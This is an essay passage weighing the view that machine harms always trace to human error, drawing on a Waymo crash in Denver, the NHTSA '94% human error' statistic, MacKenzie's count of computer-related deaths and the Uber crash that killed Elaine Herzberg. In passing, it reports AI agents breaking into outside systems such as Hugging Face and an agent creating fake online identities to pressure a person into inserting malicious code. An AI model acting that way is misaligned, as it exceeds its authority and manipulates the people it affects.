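# Are Machines Only Tools? Why Their Harms Have Been Blamed on People, and What Self-Driving Car Crashes Show

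## The argument that machines do harm only through people

When a machine is involved in an accident, people disagree about whether the machine did the harm or a person did it through the machine. According to what may be called the tool view, a computing system is an instrument without purposes of its own, so people do any harm that it causes. Several writers have applied this view to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them cite the accident record as support, because people who investigate a harm involving a machine tend to find a human mistake behind it. Automated cars are a good test of this claim because some carry a driver who must watch the road and others carry nobody.

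On 27 August 2026, an empty car belonging to the driverless-taxi company Waymo slowed and stopped on West 8th Avenue in Denver. Mark Kibler, in the van behind, stopped too and honked because he thought somebody was driving it. Seconds later, Alfredo Arrieta's car hit the back of the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both men said in CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* that they could see no reason for the car to have stopped. The street has no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk at that point, and Kibler saw nobody crossing. A Waymo spokesperson said the car had stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and then crossed. Colorado law requires vehicles to yield to pedestrians at intersections even without a marked crosswalk, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

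Nobody was seriously injured. Police cited Arrieta for following too closely and said they had "no indication that the Waymo vehicle caused the crash". Westword lists three earlier fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, and the Waymo cars were not blamed for those either. The Denver crash therefore appears to be another in which a machine was involved but a human was at fault.

### Three premises and a conclusion

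Written out, the argument that people build on such cases runs as follows.

1. The record premise: harms involving machines have so far turned out to come from human error or misuse.
2. The tool premise: this is so because machines are tools.
3. The projection premise: the same will hold for more capable and more autonomous AI.
4. Conclusion: the danger from AI is a matter of human misuse and human error.

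Anyone can check the record premise against accident reports. The projection premise is a forecast, and past cases support a forecast about a new kind of machine only if something explains why those cases turned out alike. The tool premise supplies that explanation, so the argument depends mostly on it. But if whatever a computer does counts by definition as some person's doing, the record could not have been different and is no evidence for the view. If the tool premise is instead a claim about how machines in fact behave, its defenders need to describe an accident that would count against it.

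The most complete statement of the argument is a Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). It appeared after AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves) had broken into outside computer systems several times. The columnist argues that everything people attribute to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity", and gives three examples. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disabled safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Other break-ins seem to have happened because managers left systems running unattended. When the United States bombed a primary school at the start of the Iran war, the military had relied on AI to identify the target, but humans carried out the bombing.

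The words "at some level" weaken the claim so much that it is very hard to deny, since every machine can be traced back to some person. The columnist also says that the agents are still under their handlers' control and that the handlers had stopped watching them. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because handlers may be able to control a system they aren't watching, but they aren't controlling it at the time.

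Explicit appeals to a track record are harder to find. The closest is *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), an opinion piece about the Hugging Face break-in on the conservative American site Townhall, which says "the problem, as usual, was human judgment". It gives no earlier cases to support "as usual". In *Scary AI hack?*, Jeong Gwa-ri, a literary critic and honorary professor at Yonsei University, is more guarded. He compares the agents to a robot vacuum cleaner that, told to leave no dust or clutter in the living room, throws out the sofa and the family pet. He places the greater fault on the manager who left out the constraints. He concludes that AI accidents "ultimately originate with people", but he qualifies this with "at least for now", so he accepts something like the record premise and leaves the projection premise open.

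Others accept the conclusion, or the premise that machines are tools, without relying on the record. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others, which is the misuse half of the conclusion. Karu, in *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, an article for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, maintains that malicious people commit crimes and AI agents do not, because agents are software carrying out commands under loose instructions. He compares an agent to a Labrador chasing a ball. The dog's owner can expect it to dodge a child on the way, but an AI agent, Karu writes, might do the equivalent of trampling the child if that helped with the task, and it may not follow every rule people have set for it. Karu concludes that whoever launched the software is at fault. That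 may be right, but his example also suggests that an agent is an unusual sort of tool, since it picks its own route and sometimes ignores its limits.

*AI is not an agent*, by Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is the fullest defence on principle of the premise that machines are only tools. Margaryan was replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent, not a tool. She distinguishes three framings of AI: a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that shares agency with them, and a tool under human direction. She rejects the first two because they credit machines with agency they lack. She holds that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to regulate and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines are "currently not capable of" this. Schlienger states the same premise as an analogy, that the computer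 is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand.

Margaryan cites no accidents, and her case does not need any. It has two limits as support for the larger argument. First, the word "currently" limits her claim to present machines, and the projection premise has to go beyond those. Second, her statement that AI *should* remain firmly under human control is a recommendation, which is no evidence that a system cannot slip out of control. Philosophers also dispute whether her list of requirements for agency is right.

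People invoke the tool view for quite different political purposes. The Townhall piece criticizes lawmakers who want to extend government authority over AI. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) also denies that AI can take independent actions, but he objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it lets companies like OpenAI escape blame. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the Los Angeles Times columnist quotes, likewise blames the humans who failed to engineer safe testing conditions. All three have in mind the company that built and ran the system, whereas in Denver the human at fault was a motorist with no connection to the company.

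### Which human, and attributed in what sense

"Human" in the record premise can refer to at least four parties. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the machine when the harm occurs. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A bystander is anyone else involved. On West 8th Avenue there was no operator, since the car was empty. Waymo was both developer and deployer. Kibler, Arrieta and the pedestrian, if there was one, were bystanders because they neither used nor supervised the Waymo.

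So the police faulted a bystander. The crash fits the record premise, because a human erred, but it doesn't support the tool premise, which explains harm by pointing to the people who make or use the tool. Arrieta had done neither and was just driving his own car. His error therefore tells us little about whether machines ever act on their own.

Shifting blame from one party to another can also keep the record premise true whatever happens. Denver7's *Not pumping the brakes* reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 because their software had let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. The fault was in the software, so any human error behind it was the developer's. It is fair to call that human error. But someone who counts operators' mistakes when there is an operator, bystanders' mistakes when there is a bystander, and engineers' mistakes in every other case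 will never find an exception, and the premise will then mean only that people make machines.

A person can also be part of the chain of events that leads to harm without being the wrongdoer. Alessandro Di Nuovo and Samuele Vinanzi, robotics academics at Sheffield Hallam University, overlook this in an argument that appears in Digi24's *Poate IA să distrugă omenirea?*. They think a rogue AI is unlikely to do grave harm without human help somewhere along the chain, and they infer that the human would then be the malicious actor. Yet they begin with a test from August 2026 in which an AI agent, without being told to, created online identities to pressure a person into putting malicious code into a program. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, the human in the chain would have been the agent's victim.

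"Attributed" is also ambiguous. It can refer to cause (what brought the harm about), blame (the moral reproach someone deserves for it), or liability (the legal duty to answer for it). In the Denver example, the answer is different for each.

The collision would not have happened as it did without the Waymo's stop, Kibler's stop behind it and Arrieta's failure to stop, so in that sense all three were causes. The police seem to have used a narrower sense of cause when they cleared the Waymo, closer to "broke a rule of the road". They had also cited Arrieta while they were still investigating what caused the first collision, CBS News reported. The company and Kibler still give conflicting accounts of whether the car had good reason to stop, but this doesn't affect the citation, because a driver must leave room for the vehicle in front to stop, whatever the reason.

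Arrieta told CBS News, "I look up, and my airbags are going off". This suggests he had been looking elsewhere, and most people would blame him a little for that. He and Kibler blamed the Waymo. If the car did stop for no reason, someone could reasonably blame both him and the car. A traffic citation records only that one driver broke one rule, so it doesn't show how to divide the blame.

Liability was unsettled when the reporters filed their stories. Kibler meant to call a lawyer, and Arrieta was wondering what to tell his insurer. A spokesperson for Denver's transportation department told Westword that Waymo would be liable if its car caused a crash. The statute (Colorado General Assembly, 2017) leaves liability for a crash of an automated car not under human control to existing state, federal and common law.

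An earlier incident in Denver shows more clearly that blame and liability can fall on different parties. A Waymo was parked in a bike lane when the company's cars there still had people at the wheel. According to BGR's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Blocks A Bike Lane*, the company said that the human driver, not the automated system, had chosen the spot. The city planned to send the ticket to the car's registered owner.

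### The levels of driving automation

The number of these parties present depends on how much of the driving the machine does. The usual scale for this has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
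| 1 | Driver assistance | The system handles steering or speed; the person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed together; the person must supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under limited conditions; the person must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives within set limits and needs nobody ready to take over |
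| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives everywhere and in all conditions |

In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Level 2 as well as Level 1. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip.

Level 2 and Level 4 can look alike from the pavement because the car steers itself in both, but they differ in what a person must do. In a chart, SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) tells the user of a Level 2 feature "you are driving", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, it tells the person in the driver's seat that they are not driving. Its example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi, which is what Waymo runs. In *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the driver is "fully responsible" for driving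 at Level 2, and at Level 4 the system is, within limited service areas. "Responsible" here means in charge of the driving, not legally liable for damages.

SAE International assigns these roles according to the system's design, regardless of what people actually do. In its own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (Level 1) still counts as the driver, though a negligent one. The same rule makes a Level 2 driver responsible for catching the system's mistakes. If the car steers towards a barrier and the driver fails to correct it, both the machine and the driver have made an error, and a report that names only the driver's is accurate but incomplete. Nearly every Level 2 crash that begins with a system fault can therefore be recorded as a human failure to supervise.

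NHTSA describes higher automation as removing the human driver from the chain of events that can lead to a crash, and sees this as its great promise for safety. At Level 4, it also removes the person who could otherwise be blamed for a fault in the system. The car on West 8th Avenue was empty, so only Waymo could explain why it had stopped there. If it had been a Level 2 car with somebody in the seat, police could have asked that person why they let it stop.

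## What an accident report means by human error

The best-known number behind the record premise is about ordinary cars driven by people. As Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong* recounts, NHTSA used to state on its website that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", and gave this as the reason automated vehicles could save lives. The number comes from a survey of a narrower question, and NHTSA itself had published a warning against reading it to mean that machines and roads cause very few serious crashes.

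### The survey behind the 94%

In 2005 Congress authorized NHTSA to collect information at crash scenes, because existing databases did not record why the events just before a crash happened. From July 2005 to December 2007, investigators for the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey examined 5,470 crashes of cars and other light vehicles, a sample representing an estimated 2,189,000 crashes nationwide. The statistician Santokh Singh reported the results in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015).

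For every crash, the investigators recorded what the vehicle was doing beforehand, the event that led to the first impact, the immediate reason for that event, and any associated factors that made a crash more likely. Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a wet road, drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car. The drift is the critical event, the glance is the "critical reason" for it, and the wet road is an associated factor. Singh writes that the critical reason is often the last failure in the chain of events. Investigators normally chose only one per crash.

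Investigators assigned the reason to the driver in 94% of crashes (with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points), to the vehicle in 2%, and to the surroundings, such as a slick road or glare, in another 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown. Among the driver-related reasons, 41% were failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Poor control of the car accounted for 11%, sleep and similar lapses for 7%, and other errors for the rest.

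The rule of one reason per crash greatly affects these figures, because a crash counted towards the driver's share can't also count towards the road's. Investigators named road design as the critical reason in about 1,000 of the 2.19 million crashes, or roughly one in 2,000, but this is a poor measure of how much road design matters. A badly designed junction may have been there for years before a driver misjudges it, so the driver's mistake nearly always comes last.

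The 2% figure for vehicles has a different weakness. Investigators mostly judged the vehicles by looking at the outside, without inspecting them in detail. Tyre and brake problems, which are easy to see, therefore make up more than half of the vehicle-related reasons, and Singh cautions that the figures may not represent internal faults. This method would also miss most software faults.

Singh also wrote that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault against the driver, the vehicle or the environment. Many people have used the figure in those ways. The headline of Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) puts the driver "at fault" in 94% of crashes, although the column beneath it gives the correct definition. Transport Topics' *Study* attributes to safety experts the claim that humans "cause" about 94% of crashes. One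 Maine resident, urging state legislators to pass a bill, wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data show that vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. He used the 2% figure to argue against inspections, but it came from a survey in which no vehicle was inspected closely.

### Criticism of the figure

The most prominent critic has been Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, she called NHTSA's continued use of the statistic "dangerous". Road-safety groups had written to the Transportation Secretary with the same complaint, calling the figure an "excuse" for rising numbers of crashes. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy explained that her investigators look at the road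 user, but also the vehicle, the road, the surroundings and the regulator's oversight. NHTSA seems to have dropped the statistic by then, since the interviewer asked why she had thought it so important to remove it.

The figure still has some value. Drivers do make mistakes before nearly all crashes, as even critics of the statistic accept, and knowing the last failure before a crash helps anyone designing a device to prevent it. NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) presents the survey alongside the crash-avoidance features then appearing in new cars, such as lane-departure warnings. In a 2022 manual for a study of fatal medium-truck crashes, NHTSA still set out to identify critical reasons, along with causal factors. None of this justifies saying that crashes are "due to" human error.

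They also do not show how many crashes would be avoided if machines took over the driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, tried to estimate this from the same survey. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) used the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the driver-related factors into five groups: failures to perceive a hazard, wrong predictions about other road users, bad plans or decisions (such as speeding), poor execution of a manoeuvre, and incapacity through drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

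They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, and assumed that these vehicles would prevent any crash that came only from a failure of perception or that involved an incapacitated driver. Perception failures alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacity for 10%, so about a third would be prevented. Even this estimate assumes perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. The other two-thirds could still happen if the cars were designed to take the same risks as people.

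Investigators in the original survey chose a recognition failure as the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes (41% of the driver-related ones), whereas IIHS found that perception failures were the only driver-related factor in 23%. The categories don't match exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from crashes in which the driver failed to see something and also did something else wrong, such as going too fast. The critical reason doesn't show these combinations because investigators chose only one for each crash.

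Developers of automated cars dispute that their vehicles would drive like people. They say they already program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, according to RK Motors' *IIHS Study*, a post on a car dealer's blog. This reply is reasonable, because planning and decision errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes IIHS studied, and a car that keeps to the speed limit and leaves a proper gap would avoid some of those. The one-third estimate applies to cars that see better than people but otherwise choose as people do, so it isn't a forecast for cars with more cautious software. The study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, also treats the outcome as a matter of design.

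The study also shows that much of what investigators call human error is error in tasks that any driver, human or machine, has to do, such as judging a gap in traffic or choosing a speed. In 2005 people did nearly all of the driving, so they made nearly all of these mistakes. If software misjudged the same gap, the crash would look much the same, but an investigator would attribute the mistake to the vehicle. The 94% therefore mostly reflects who was driving, and it can't show whether machines make such mistakes when they drive.

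### How people settle on one cause

An invented crash shows the problem of choosing a single cause. A driver is delivering parcels by van at night in the rain, travelling at 50 km/h. An unlit trailer is standing in the lane ahead and becomes visible at 60 metres. Just then the driver looks down at a tablet for two seconds, and the van travels 28 metres. It travels another 14 before the driver's foot reaches the brake, and on the worn road surface it needs 24 more to stop. The total is 66 metres, so the van hits the trailer. The van also has automatic emergency braking, which should have started with 30 metres to go and would have stopped it in time, but the software did not detect the unlit trailer.

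All four conditions were necessary for the crash. If the driver had kept looking ahead, the van would have stopped in 38 metres. A sound road surface would have cut the braking distance to 14 metres and the total stopping distance to 56 metres. Without the trailer there would have been nothing to hit, and with better software the van would have braked by itself. Even so, people who ask different questions about this crash will name different causes.

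| Who asks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer | Was the driver watching the road? | The glance at the tablet |
| The driver's lawyer | Drivers glance down all the time, so why did this glance end in a crash? | The unlit trailer |
| A highway engineer | Why do vehicles take so long to stop on this stretch? | The worn surface |
| The van's manufacturer | Why did the van not stop itself? | The braking software |

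All four answers are true. An investigator following the rules of the 2005–2007 survey would probably have recorded a distracted driver, so the crash would have counted toward the 94%. The investigator might have listed the worn surface as an associated factor but might not have recorded the software fault.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people choosing a cause tend to pick out whatever was abnormal and treat the rest as background. Every fire needs oxygen, but nobody calls oxygen the cause of a house fire. If a fire broke out in a factory process that has to exclude oxygen, a leak that let some in would be the obvious cause. They also noticed that people tracing a harm backwards tend to stop when they reach a deliberate human act. If someone sets a house on fire on purpose, people say the arsonist caused the fire, whatever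 made them want to do it.

The second habit doesn't help much with most crashes. The van driver looked at the tablet deliberately but did not mean to hit anything, and drivers who fall asleep or misjudge a bend don't mean to cause harm either. So the reason for stopping at the driver has to be that the driver did something abnormal, and what counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. The glance was abnormal by the rules of the road, but it may have been routine for delivery drivers, in which case the trailer may have been the only unusual thing. Hart and Honoré made a similar point about famine. A farmer may say drought caused it, while an international food agency may say the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves.

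Accident researchers have objected to ending an investigation at "human error". In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent ones. People at the controls commit active failures, and the effects appear almost at once. Latent failures, such as a poor design or a badly planned maintenance schedule, can go unnoticed for years until something triggers them. In his view, others have often created most of the conditions for an accident before the operator acts. Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* treats an error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. Dekker argues that an investigator who finds an error should ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. In the invented crash, the employer may have set the tablet to demand an answer within ten seconds. Changing that setting for every driver would then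 achieve more than telling one driver to look up.

Official bodies have adopted much of this. NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), the announcement of a lecture by Homendy, describes human error as inevitable and says the NTSB aims to find its root cause. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends against automatically blaming misuse when a failure involves an operator, because the design may have contributed. In March 2026 the NTSB took the same approach to two fatal crashes of Fords with a hands-free driving system, and pointed to both drivers' overreliance on the automation and gaps in federal oversight. The old survey files can also support this sort of work. A study for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) used their photographs and narratives to test whether crashes could be grouped by the events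 that set them off.

One objection to looking further back is that the search has no natural end. Behind the tablet is a manager, and behind the manager is a customer who wants parcels by nine. An investigator who pursues every cause may never recommend anything. Investigators usually stop at a cause that somebody could change, which is sensible, but this choice again depends on their purpose.

A defender of the tool view can accept everything Reason and Dekker say, because they mostly trace accidents back to designers, managers and regulators, who are people too. But the defender can no longer cite a tally of operators' mistakes as evidence that the machines were sound, since the tally records where investigators stopped, and many stopped before examining the machine.

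### Deaths involving computers up to 1992

The cars in the 94% survey contained little software that could make a driving decision. A 1994 article by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie is closer to what the record premise claims, because he tried to count every accidental death worldwide, up to the end of 1992, in which a computer had played an important part. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of his essays, he calls the result a modest contribution from incomplete data.

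MacKenzie's definitions were broad in some respects. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including an industrial robot or a programmable pacemaker. The computer had to help cause a death for him to count it, but it didn't have to malfunction. He included cases where people misunderstood a working system or trusted it too much. He left out deaths from weapons that worked as intended, and Brian Martin, who reviewed the book, thought the definitions too narrow partly for that reason.

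MacKenzie looked for cases in every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been collecting reports of computer failures since 1976. He looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each one, and dropped cases in which the computer's role turned out to be slight. Most of the reports came from the English-language press, so air disasters were well covered, but a death at an automated factory machine could easily go unreported.

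MacKenzie found 1,075 deaths, plus an unknown number in "the tens" from one hospital, and gave the total as 1,100 ± 1,000. The range is wide because both the definition and the coverage are uncertain. A stricter definition could exclude most of the cases, although he thought getting much below 100 would take "bizarre definitions". Missing cases might add about 1,000 deaths at most. He had no figures for how much people used these systems, so he could not calculate a rate.

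| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in human-computer interaction | 988, plus "tens" | 92% |
| Physical faults or interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information to classify | 9 | 1% |

MacKenzie gave the deaths as counts, and the percentages here are calculated from them. Interaction, which involves people, accounts for 92% of the deaths. That figure supports the record premise less strongly than it seems to, because three air disasters caused 816 of the 988 interaction deaths: the crash of an airliner in Antarctica in 1979, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988. Without those three, interaction is still the largest group, but its share falls to about two-thirds of the remaining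 deaths.

The numbers for software may also be too low. MacKenzie points out that a broken part often survives a crash, whereas a software error or a burst of radio interference usually leaves no physical trace. He also cites the software-safety specialist Martyn Thomas, who suggested that investigators are more than twice as likely to blame the pilot if the pilot died in the crash. Both effects would make the table count too many cases as human error. Deaths are hard to count even in the clearest software cases. MacKenzie attributes only two deaths to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, because other patients who received overdoses were already dying of cancer. The National Research Council puts the number at more than five.

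Later evidence on medical devices points to the same uncertainty. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration finding that faulty software caused 242 of 3,140 device recalls (7.7%) between 1992 and 1998. It also cites an older government study of more than 1,000 device failures, of which only 1% had been reported to the regulator. The speaker at a 2018 Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm in hospitals called for independent research because nobody had established how many patients suffer preventable death or serious injury.

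#### Why "interaction" does not mean "operator's fault"

MacKenzie's largest category covers accidents in which a person and a computer each did something that would have been harmless if the other had behaved differently. It can easily be mistaken for a list of operators' errors. He writes that fixing blame in such cases is contentious, because designers blame the operators and operators blame the system. The 2002 edition of Neumann's own list, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, has separate codes for accidental misuse, confusion at the interface and flaws in the design.

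The hospital with the uncertain death toll, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, is a good example. For one kind of cancer treatment, its staff had always corrected by hand for the distance between the radiation source and the patient's skin. In 1982 the hospital introduced a computerized planning system that already made this correction. Nobody realised, so staff kept making it too, and about 1,000 patients received too little radiation before anyone noticed in 1991. The fault lay in the changeover, since the software calculated correctly and the staff followed their usual procedure.

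In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to set a gentle descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The control unit displayed both settings as two-digit numbers, with a letter code to show which was in use. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits. The aircraft also lacked a ground-proximity alarm, because the airline thought such alarms gave too many false warnings. An investigator could truthfully record a pilot's error, but the redesign suggests that the display had made the error easier. Engineers call this sort of accident "mode confusion", in which the software does what its designers intended but the pilots expect something else.

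On the *Vincennes*, the combat system correctly tracked the Iranian airliner as it climbed. The crew, under great stress from fighting off several small boats, believed it was descending towards them. Their large display could not show altitude in real time, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later recommended looking at a way to add it. A less computerized American ship nearby identified the airliner correctly. "Operator error" is therefore an incomplete account of why the crew got it wrong, though this doesn't clear them of responsibility for deciding to fire.

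The robot deaths also follow a pattern. Nearly all the victims had gone within reach of a robot that was still switched on, usually despite instructions not to. MacKenzie argues that designers should have foreseen this, because workers went in to clean the machine or clear a snag, sometimes under pressure to keep production going, and some early installations had no barriers.

MacKenzie's software category also mixes technical and human causes. It consists of the two Therac-25 deaths and the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to track an incoming Scud missile. A mistake in an upgrade had introduced a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. Restarting it, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock, but the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The army had warned users about "very long run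 times" without treating the matter as urgent, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Somebody looking for human error could have blamed the crew for not restarting the system, or the officials who had assumed that nobody would run it for so long.

His conclusion that purely technical causes have been rare means that technical faults usually occurred together with human or organisational ones. He also doubted that the record was a good guide to the future, because people were giving computers more complex and more dangerous work. He thought software had killed so few people, despite its many errors, because engineers distrusted it. They were slow to put it in charge of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added backup systems and hardware interlocks (physical devices that block a dangerous action whatever the software commands). If he is right, software's share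 of the deaths is small partly because engineers had let it do so little on its own.

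## Crashes of cars that a person must supervise

By 2018 several companies were letting software drive test cars through city traffic, with a person in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes. Tesla had been selling a more limited system, Autopilot, to the public since 2015. After crashes of both kinds of car, investigators, prosecutors and juries have had to decide how much responsibility to assign to the person and how much to the software and its maker.

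### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber was testing the car, which it had fitted with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as a safety driver (an employee who sits in a test vehicle to take over if the automation fails).

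The car recorded what its software was doing, so investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
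| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the left lane |
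| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, registered an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. To predict where an object would go, it used the object's type and earlier positions, but whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software kept reclassifying her and discarding the positions that showed she was crossing.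 It might have predicted her path if it had tracked her continuously as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for that.

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because false detections could otherwise make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not sound an alarm during that time to prompt her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

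The wait probably mattered less than the failures before it. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it rise by only 5 each second. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car slightly would usually have given her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in this result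 and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, which the standard car either missed or hit much more slowly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and ran both systems together.

Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. One of her phones streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its log shows that she had not touched it. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while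 the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 its test cars carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to make notes. Uber then simplified the note-taking and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but seldom checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no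 safety department.

#### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively, and not taking adequate measures against the loss of attention that sets in when automation nearly always works. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

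The list does not include the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian as a separate cause. The board reasoned that an experimental system will sometimes fail, so safety depends on the backups. This is sound advice for anyone running a test programme, but it also means that the ranking of causes follows from how Uber divided the work. The driver's failure seems to come first because Uber had made her the safeguard against the software's failures. Either an attentive driver or better software would probably have prevented the crash. When Uber simulated it with a version of the software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

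In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash predictable and wrote that he thought both Vasquez and Uber's managers had become complacent about the automation. He also wrote that more than 90% of crashes are typically related to driver error, so a version of the 94% figure appears in the board's report too.

Uber's earlier record would have given little warning. From September 2016 until Herzberg's death, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. The Uber car hit something in only two, striking a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the safety driver swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. In February 2018 a supporter of the record premise could have pointed out that people caused nearly all of these. Uber's cars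 had also driven the Mill Avenue route about 50,000 times. None of this revealed that the software could lose track of a person walking across the road.

#### Who faced charges

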